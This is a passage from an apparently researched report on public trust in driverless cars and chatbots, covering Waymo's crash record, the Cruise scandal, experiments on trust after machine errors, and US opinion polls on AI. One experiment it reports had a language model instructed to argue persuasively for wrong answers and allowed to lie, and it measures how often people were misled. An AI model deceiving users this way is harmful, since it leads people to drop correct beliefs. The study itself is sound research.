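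Some of Waymo's advantage comes from its cars often driving empty. Jang found nobody inside the car in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger, and 66% of human crashes. If every Waymo had carried a passenger and injuries had risen in proportion, the company's 82% reduction would fall to roughly 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would bring it to about 59%, which is still a large reduction. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent.

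Streetsblog USA calls human drivers a "way too low" bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A passenger who chooses a Waymo over a careful taxi driver may therefore gain less than these figures suggest. But the average driver is a reasonable baseline for pedestrians, who can't choose who drives past them.

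The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. The comparison is fair for those roads because the human figures come from the same places, but it is weak evidence about how the cars would compare with human drivers on motorways or in snow.

Waymo has not driven far enough to establish its death rate. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse. Waymo had not quite reached that distance by June, and one of its empty cars was in a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped traffic in San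 Francisco. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. Its low rate of serious crashes makes a low death rate likely but does not prove it.

### What ended Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until a crash on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its usual procedure of pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

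Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not mention it when they met regulators. A law firm Cruise later hired found that the staff had relied on a video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the car's first stop, which Cruise disputed. The department received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

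Cruise halted driverless operations across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

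An earlier crash gives some idea of how the department might have responded to the error alone. After a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department asked the company to halve its fleet but let it keep its permits. Cruise also seems to have had a real safety problem. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, calculated that its driverless cars had about 59 to 64 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 14 for Waymo. Both companies had to report even minor contact, so different reporting rules can't explain the gap.

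The dragging alone might have been enough to bring a suspension. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the state's governor suspended the company's tests there, and Uber sold the division in 2020. But the concealment gave regulators, who relied heavily on companies' own reports, a reason to doubt everything else Cruise told them. The concealment probably accounts for most of the penalties and departures, and for much of the time Cruise lost. All the fines were for what Cruise had told regulators rather than for the crash itself. GM's decision to give up more than a year later had more to do with money, although Cruise would have been easier to keep funding if it had kept its permits.

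### Fear of driverless cars since 2017

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid (%) |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78 |
| Late 2017 | 63 |
| Spring 2018 | 73 |
| Early 2019 | just over 70 |
| 2021 | 54 |
| 2022 | 55 |
| 2023 | 68 |
| 2024 | 66 |
| 2025 | 61 |

Mistakes may explain the 2018 rise in fear of driverless cars. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, links it to several well-known crashes, two of them fatal. The largest increase, from 55% to 68% between 2022 and 2023 (Teslarati, 2024), is harder to explain this way, because AAA published the higher figure in March 2023, seven months before the Cruise crash. In the next survey, after the crash, the figure was two points lower.

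Some of the fear of driverless cars may concern driver support systems, which need an attentive human. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans expected support systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. Because these systems differ from Waymo's, their crashes are little evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are.

Fear then fell to 61% in 2025, as InsideEVs reports, while the share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13%. The survey had only 888 respondents, so the five-point fall in fear could be chance. Trust was still below the 15% that Kelley Blue Book gives for 2022. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Fear was still above its 2022 level despite this growth and Waymo's good safety record.

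A separate survey series shows that U.S. drivers distinguish between kinds of automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that trust in driver assistance rose while trust in full self-driving fell. Drivers also became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis but more comfortable with driverless trains. Malfunction was the most common worry, and 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about a fully self-driving car malfunctioning. The foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped these views, but its survey could not test this.

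Opinion may have shifted since. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reported in October that Americans were becoming more open to the cars. Safety is not the only obstacle. In Britain, Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, found that people's greatest fear was job losses, and a lower crash rate would not reduce that fear.

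### People who have taken a ride

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, describes a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. TBD National Center, which ran a University of Texas survey, reports that nearly 72% of past riders and about a quarter of adults overall were at least somewhat comfortable.

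Riding probably reassures people, but these surveys can't show by how much, because people who are already comfortable are more likely to book a ride. Even if the whole gap in Pew's survey came from experience, the national figure would change slowly. It would rise from 7% to only 12% if a fifth of Americans had taken a ride and riders and non-riders kept their present levels of comfort. Even in Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's largest markets, just 5% of residents had recently used a driverless taxi service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

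### Local anger over Waymo's mistakes

In October 2025 a Waymo driverless car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for voters in each county to decide whether to allow driverless cars. That December a power cut left Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights around the city, and the company suspended its service.

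The Austin school district counted about 20 times between August and early December when Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses. It asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off. Waymo refused but later recalled its software. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 miles an hour, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

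Of these incidents, only the one in Santa Monica would count as an injury crash. Passing a school bus usually hurts nobody, but it puts children's lives at serious risk, and a fleet that blocks the streets during a power cut can delay ambulances without hitting anything. The crash rate leaves out most of this behaviour, so residents who complained about it were not necessarily ignoring the statistics.

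Waymo kept growing despite the anger. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove about 29 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with 54 million in all the years before. In Austin, they drove almost as many miles in those six months as in all the time before. Mileage depends partly on how many cars Waymo puts on the road, but the company would have had little reason to add cars if passengers had stayed away.

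### What carries over to chatbots

The comparison with human drivers works because a mile and an injury mean much the same whoever is driving. Some uses of generative AI have a similar measure. A hospital can count omissions in discharge notes by doctors and by AI, and a court could count invented citations per thousand filings. General use of a chatbot has no comparable unit, since users may ask for a recipe, a diagnosis or a poem.

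Regulators also have far better data on driverless cars than on chatbots. American law requires companies to report driverless crashes, while most chatbot errors become public only if a user, journalist or judge describes them. But the crash data includes mileage only for Waymo, and the database of invented citations similarly lacks the total number of AI-assisted filings. A rule requiring AI companies to report harmful errors would therefore produce an error rate only if they also had to disclose how much people used their systems for the same kind of task.

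In *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It's Almost Comical*, Tangermann quotes the remark that "if Waymo worked as well as ChatGPT, they'd be dead". The remark is a fair warning against using Waymo's record as evidence that chatbots are reliable. But Waymo expanded over years, one mapped city at a time, while chatbots accept almost any request from anyone.

Driverless cars also differ from chatbots in who bears the risk. Most people can decline to use a chatbot, though they may still be harmed by somebody else's use of one, while a pedestrian in San Francisco cannot opt out of sharing the streets with Waymo's cars. People who will never book a ride therefore have a reason to care about the cars' mistakes, apart from any tendency to judge machines more harshly than humans.

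Direct experience is less useful for judging the reliability of chatbots than of driverless cars. A passenger usually notices if a car brakes too late or drives through a red light, so a hundred uneventful rides are reasonable evidence of competent driving, though not of how the car handles rare emergencies. Someone who has received a hundred plausible answers from a chatbot may have believed several false ones without finding out. Their trust could grow just as a passenger's does, even if the chatbot's accuracy did not justify it.

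## Experiments on trust after a machine errs

Experiments can show how an error affects trust more easily than surveys can, because experimenters choose at random who sees a machine fail. In a survey, the people who saw the error may already have differed from everyone else, as riders in driverless cars may have. Some experiments find that people abandon a machine too quickly after it errs, while others find that people follow it even when it is wrong. Much of this difference comes from whether participants found out about the errors.

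### Seeing a better forecaster make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a person. "Algorithm aversion" has become the usual term for avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the human alternative.

In the first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well each applicant had later done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In a practice round of 15 applicants, some participants saw how far off the model's forecasts were, some saw how far off their own were, and some saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for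 ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38. People who had seen the model's results were still much less likely to bet on it, but seeing their own errors did not make them significantly less likely to bet on their own forecasts. Two of the other studies asked people to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers, and another offered a choice between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. The table compares participants who had seen both forecasters' results with those who had not seen the model's. The falls in the last column are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming that between 30% and 70% of these participants chose the model.

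| Task | Alternative to the model | Participants | Person's average error compared with the model's | Fall in share choosing the model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Own forecasts | 361 | 15% larger | 37–41 |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 410 | 97% larger | 12–13 |
| Airline passengers, repeated | Own forecasts | 1,036 | 90% larger | 14–16 |
| Business students | A stranger's forecasts | 354 | 15% larger | 22–24 |

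Of the people who saw both forecasters across the five studies, 83% saw the model do better in practice. Among that 83%, the fall was still statistically significant in three of the four studies in the table. The researchers ran the larger airline study as a direct repeat of the smaller one because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15. Seeing the errors gave people a more accurate idea of the model but led them to a worse decision, because the bet depended only on whether the model beat the person. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the person chose the person.

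Most participants in that study who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right still bet on it after seeing it err, although seeing its errors reduced the share who did so from 63% to 55%.

The same three researchers tested a remedy in a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In three studies, people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very limited changes. The result fits Sunstein and Gaffe's *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), which lists a desire for agency among the causes. Users can nearly always edit a chatbot's draft, so they may tolerate errors in it that they would not accept from a system whose decision is final.

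### Why other experiments find a preference for algorithms

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The result held for judgements about a photograph, the popularity of a song and romantic attraction.

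The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants did not see the algorithm's results before using its advice. Dietvorst's participants also preferred the machine at first. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Among those who had seen both make forecasts, the ratings were almost equal, at 2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves.

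Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative and the kind of task. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred the algorithm less strongly when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on it less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Logg and colleagues review earlier studies in which people preferred friends to software for recommending books, films and jokes, and followed a doctor's advice about an operation more often than a computer's.

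Both patterns appear in an experiment with a language model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. After each discussion, they could change their answer, and then learned the correct one. The adviser argued for the right answer on either all of the first four questions or only two. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

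| Adviser | After four right out of four (%) | After two right out of four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | 55 |
| Another participant | 51 | 45 |

GPT-5 won 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. Two errors lowered GPT-5's persuasiveness by 35 points and the human advisers' by only 6. GPT-5 with a poor record was still at least as persuasive as a person with a perfect one, although its larger drop resembles algorithm aversion. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. The human advisers often argued badly even for correct answers, so a good record did not help them much, which may be why errors hurt them so little.

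A machine may also escape blame when a person works with it. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a technician's failure reduced trust in the technician but did not significantly change trust in the AI. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so the result is only weak evidence that people blame the human more.

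### When users never learn that the answer was wrong

Chatbot users often don't find out about errors, unlike the participants in those experiments, and Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters. In their first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. After four conversations, each followed by the correct answer, the always-right assistant persuaded 95% of students on the fifth question, the half-right one 80% and the always-wrong one 61%. Even 61% was well above the roughly 40% the researchers would have expected by chance, since students were unsure of their answers to that question.

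Another 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. The three assistants persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, so four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the assistant's influence.

A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned the feedback at random and made persuasion harder. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table covers the half of the students who had full conversations. The rest saw only a one-line hint, which was much less persuasive.

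| Talked out of a correct answer | After four right answers (%) | After four wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67 | 21 |
| Without feedback | 38 | 48 |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. In the earlier experiment, students without feedback did rate the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally on the final question. Knowing the subject helped more. Across all the experiments, the researchers estimate that a language model would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident.

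These figures probably overstate the influence of an ordinary chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. The lack of feedback is realistic, however. If a lawyer files an invented citation, the other side will probably point it out, but someone who asks about a diet or a historical event may never discover that the answer was wrong.

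### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others.

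| Share of questions answered correctly (%) | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no pay for accuracy or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, pay for accuracy and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted the assistant on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Those with access to it were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although it was wrong about half the time. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

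This is clear evidence of over-reliance, because people accepted wrong output they could have checked. But the assistant still helped overall. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, higher than the 45.8% that people managed alone. They would have done better without the assistant only if its error rate had been above about 64%, assuming they followed it just as readily at other error rates. For the people in the third experiment who received pay and feedback, and did much better alone, that limit would have been about 47%. Both limits are high because people often get these questions wrong by themselves. The limit would be much lower for an expert working on a familiar subject.

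Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their results don't show that everyone who followed a wrong answer had stopped thinking, since some may have read the assistant's explanation and found it convincing.

The third experiment paid 238 of its 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every question whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the assistant gave them, while the other participants rejected 20%. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that rewarding accuracy made people rely on wrong advice less and override it more. Without a reward, people who received the advice largely stopped saying "I don't know", so they answered more questions than people who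 had no advice, but got fewer right.

Like the programmers in METR's first trial, people can misjudge how much AI has helped them. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 participants did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Someone who believes the work is good has little reason to check it, so users may find it hard to correct over-reliance on their own.

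### Warnings, explanations and apologies

The wording of an answer can also affect how much people rely on a system. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several experiments on this. In one, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. Wording such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Like an agent's confidence scores, these warnings help only if the system gives them mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

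In a later experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied more on an AI system's answers, both right and wrong, when the answers came with an explanation. Adding sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but this effect would be weaker in ordinary use because people rarely open the links in AI search summaries.

In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied the fault. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial worked worst. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, whose users may not notice a mistake until long after the conversation.

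### Easy mistakes and hard ones

People seem to lower their opinion of a system more after a mistake that no competent person would make than after an understandable one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a school mathematics problem, then showed them its result on another problem. A failure lowered their expectations more if most people would have found that problem easy. They were wrong to react this way, because ChatGPT 3.5, the version tested, was no more likely to solve problems that people found easy. It solved 82% of the problems overall, compared with 67% for people.

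Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice about where to install the seat is useless, but it is a more understandable mistake than advice about baby food. Trust fell 75% further among parents who saw the less understandable kind of mistake. Of these parents, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. Only 1.3% and 3.3% respectively went on to use the chatbot, or about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence on later use is limited.

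Even understandable mistakes considerably lower people's ratings of an AI system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated a system meant to spot anyone near the track. A perfect system scored about 95. The average rating was 28.8 points lower when the system missed people who were hard to see, and only another 12.3 points lower than that when it missed people in plain view.

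The effect on use is less certain. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures on simple diagrams did reduce how useful people expected AI to be, as in the other studies. Participants had seen ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they may have had less need to judge the tool by the kind of mistake it made.

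### Whether trust recovers as errors become rarer

The bids in that experiment also varied less with the error rate than the tool's expected value did. A person who cared only about expected winnings, and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate shown, would have paid up to 45 cents after one failure in ten, 35 after three and 25 after five. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. By that standard, participants valued the worst tool about right but the best one far too little. Some may have bid less because they doubted their ability to write a good prompt or disliked the effort. Even so, the gap suggests that a large fall in errors may increase people's willingness to use a tool by much less than it increases the tool's value. However, the experiment compared different groups of people, and none of them watched a tool improve.

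Trust can fall within minutes. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants sided with the assistant that was right half the time in 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. The researchers did not test whether trust recovers when a run of correct answers follows the errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues did in 2023, using a betting game in which a system answered questions and stated how confident it was. A few confident wrong answers damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. The system gave simple multiple-choice recommendations, so trust in a chatbot that people use every day might recover at a different speed.

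Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Ming Yin and others in which participants relied more on systems described as more accurate. Those systems gave advice in simple, fixed formats. Jones and colleagues found no earlier study of persuasion by chatbots that systematically varied how accurate people believed the chatbot to be.

None of the experiments described here covers people who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 and now hear that its successor makes far fewer mistakes. These people experienced the old error rate themselves but have only a company's word, or a benchmark score, for the new one. An experiment could let people see one version fail, tell half of them that a better version had replaced it, and measure how many tried again.

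## Opinion polls on AI, 2023 to 2026

Polls that repeat a question can show whether public opinion of AI changed while the models improved, but they seldom show why. In one American series, confidence in the accuracy of AI's answers has risen since 2024, but in a shorter one it has stayed flat. More Americans now expect AI to harm jobs and society. Journalists often call all of these opinions "trust in AI", though they have moved in different directions.

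### Confidence in AI's answers

The clearest rise in confidence is in polls by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In August 2024, 64% of American adults were not very or not at all confident that information from AI was reliable and factual. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports 49% for the same question, from AP-NORC interviews with 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. Both polls had about a thousand respondents, so chance can't plausibly explain a fall of 15 points. Most of the change was to the middle answer, "somewhat confident", which rose from 30% to 41%. Only 9% were very or extremely confident, up from 5%. AP-NORC also found low confidence among 61% in October 2023, but that question mentioned only chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bing Chat, while the later ones also covered search results.

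A second AP-NORC question shows a similar trend. The share of adults who do not trust chatbots at all for information about the government fell from 61% to 41% in those two years. The share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what federal agencies tell them also fell, from 18% to 11%, so the change does not simply reflect a more trusting public. Chatbots still rank below every other source on the list, with 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 20% for national newspapers.

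Quinnipiac University's polls of Americans found no such improvement over a shorter period. Asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI, 75% answered "only some of the time" or "hardly ever" in April 2025, and 76% did in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The second poll covered 1,397 adults, interviewed by telephone from 19 to 23 March, and had a margin of error of 3.3 points (EMARKETER, *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI*, 2026). The headline of The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* is therefore wrong about trust, and the article itself acknowledges that the numbers were virtually unchanged.

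The two series don't necessarily conflict. AP-NORC's covers two years and Quinnipiac's only the eleven months in the middle, so confidence could have risen before April 2025, after March 2026, or both. The questions also differ, and someone who has moved from "not very confident" to "somewhat confident" might still say that AI can be trusted only some of the time.

Question wording affects the reported level of trust even more than the trend. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 adults how much they trusted the information provided by AI, and 5% answered "a lot" and 45% "some" (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). A journalist could therefore report that 50% of Americans trust AI's information (NORC), or 21% (Quinnipiac, counting "most" or "almost all" of the time), or 9% (AP-NORC, counting the very and extremely confident). Someone who considers AI useful but fallible could be counted in the 50% but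 not in the 21% or the 9%. Joining the three figures in date order would suggest that trust collapsed between November 2025 and August 2026, but none of the polls found such a collapse.

### What people know about hallucination

Most polls measure trust in AI but not whether people have noticed its errors. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 American adults about both in an online survey from 7 to 16 October 2025. Of these, 53% said that AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real, and 22% disagreed.

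Only 40% of respondents said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating", but 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive. About two-thirds rejected the idea that internet access stops AI from making things up. The most common misconception, held by 18%, was that a well-written prompt always produces the truth. Another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed with this.

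Awareness of errors did not lead most people to dismiss the technology. Almost half (49%) agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, and 26% disagreed. Only 26% thought that it can tell what is true from what is false. Those views are compatible, since a system can be right most of the time without reliably recognising when it is wrong. The Wisconsin team has not repeated these questions, so the survey can't show whether people now notice more errors than before.

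### Jobs, companies and society

Opinion about AI's wider effects became more negative in 2026. Gallup and Bentley University have run an annual survey since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and close to the 40% recorded in 2023. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% after rising gradually for two years.

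Two other organisations have asked related questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one from February and March 2026 and the other from 16 June to 19 July. Most respondents took part in both.

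| Poll | Opinion | Earlier (%) | Later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31 (2025) | 39 (2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 73 (2025) | 79 (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44 (Apr 2025) | 55 (Mar 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56 (Apr 2025) | 70 (Mar 2026) |
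| AP-NORC | AI will do more to hurt society than help it | 44 (Sept 2025) | 52 (Aug 2026) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59 (Aug 2024) | 59 (Feb 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42 (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39 (June–July 2026) |

The large increases all concern harm and jobs, and are measured from polls taken in 2025. Views of AI companies were already poor in 2024 and have not changed. In the Annenberg surveys, the overall view of AI held steady over four months while opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, so people can turn against one consequence of AI without changing their general opinion of it.

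Gallup's respondents became slightly more impressed with what AI can do, even as their view of its effects worsened. Gallup asks whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Since 2023, the share answering "worse" has fallen by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the shift was to "about as well" rather than "better", and respondents still rate AI below humans on every task.

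Adults under 30 turned against AI earlier and more sharply than older people. According to Gallup, the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Doubts about accuracy are probably not the main reason. In NORC's November poll, 55% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 50% of all adults. The sample of under-30s was small, but the poll gave no sign that they found AI's answers especially unreliable. Gallup did find a 13-point rise in the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, more than twice the rise among all adults.

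### Users and non-users

People who use AI more often also trust it more. NORC found that 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives have at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. People who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and those who are disappointed by it may stop, so a single poll can't separate these effects.

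If familiarity built confidence on that scale, the spread of AI should have raised the national figure. In NORC's polls, the share of adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. If each group had the same level of trust in April as in November, the change in use alone would have raised the share with at least some trust from roughly 43% to 51%. Quinnipiac found a smaller fall in non-use over its eleven months, from 33% to 27%. That would imply a rise in trust of only about 3 points, too small for its polls to detect. Trust could therefore have stayed flat as use rose because new users kept their doubts, or because the expected gain was small.

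AI use may not be rising everywhere. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16% between late winter and summer, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Students' holidays may explain some of this, but daily use also fell among people over 65.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 51% of adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, and asked these non-users why. Of the non-users, 45% (about 23% of all adults) called distrust of the chatbots' accuracy a major reason, fewer than cited lack of interest (60%) or concern about personal information (54%). Fixing the errors would persuade fewer than 23% of adults to start using chatbots, because respondents could give several reasons and many would still have the others. Two-thirds of non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot within a year.

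By contrast, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots make them better informed, and only 10% said that chatbots make them less informed. In the summer Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. The gap was smaller on the accuracy of news and information online, which 49% of heavy users and 57% of non-users expected AI to harm. That question covers fake videos and propaganda as well as chatbots' mistakes, so a person can rely on a chatbot every day and still expect AI to make the internet less reliable.

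### What Claude users worry about

The largest collection of users' views is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude sorted their answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People named 2.3 concerns on average.

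At some point in the interview, 37% of participants discussed bad decisions or wasted effort caused by AI's unreliability, and about four-fifths of them had seen such problems themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had seen them, yet lawyers were also the group most likely to report that AI had improved their decisions. Concern about jobs and the economy, not unreliability, best predicted a person's overall opinion of AI.

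These interviews are good evidence that people can run into errors and still find AI worth using. They don't measure how many people stopped using Claude because of errors, since they covered only people who still used it. The participants also chose to talk to an AI about AI, and 67% of them had a positive view of it, so their ranking of concerns can't be taken as the public's.

A survey of the American public produced a different ranking. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears in November and December 2025. Job loss came first, at 64%, followed by people becoming dependent on AI for thinking, at 56%. The two studies asked their questions differently, so the percentages aren't comparable. The different ranking is still plausible, since people who use a chatbot every day have more occasion to be annoyed by its mistakes.

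### Differences between countries

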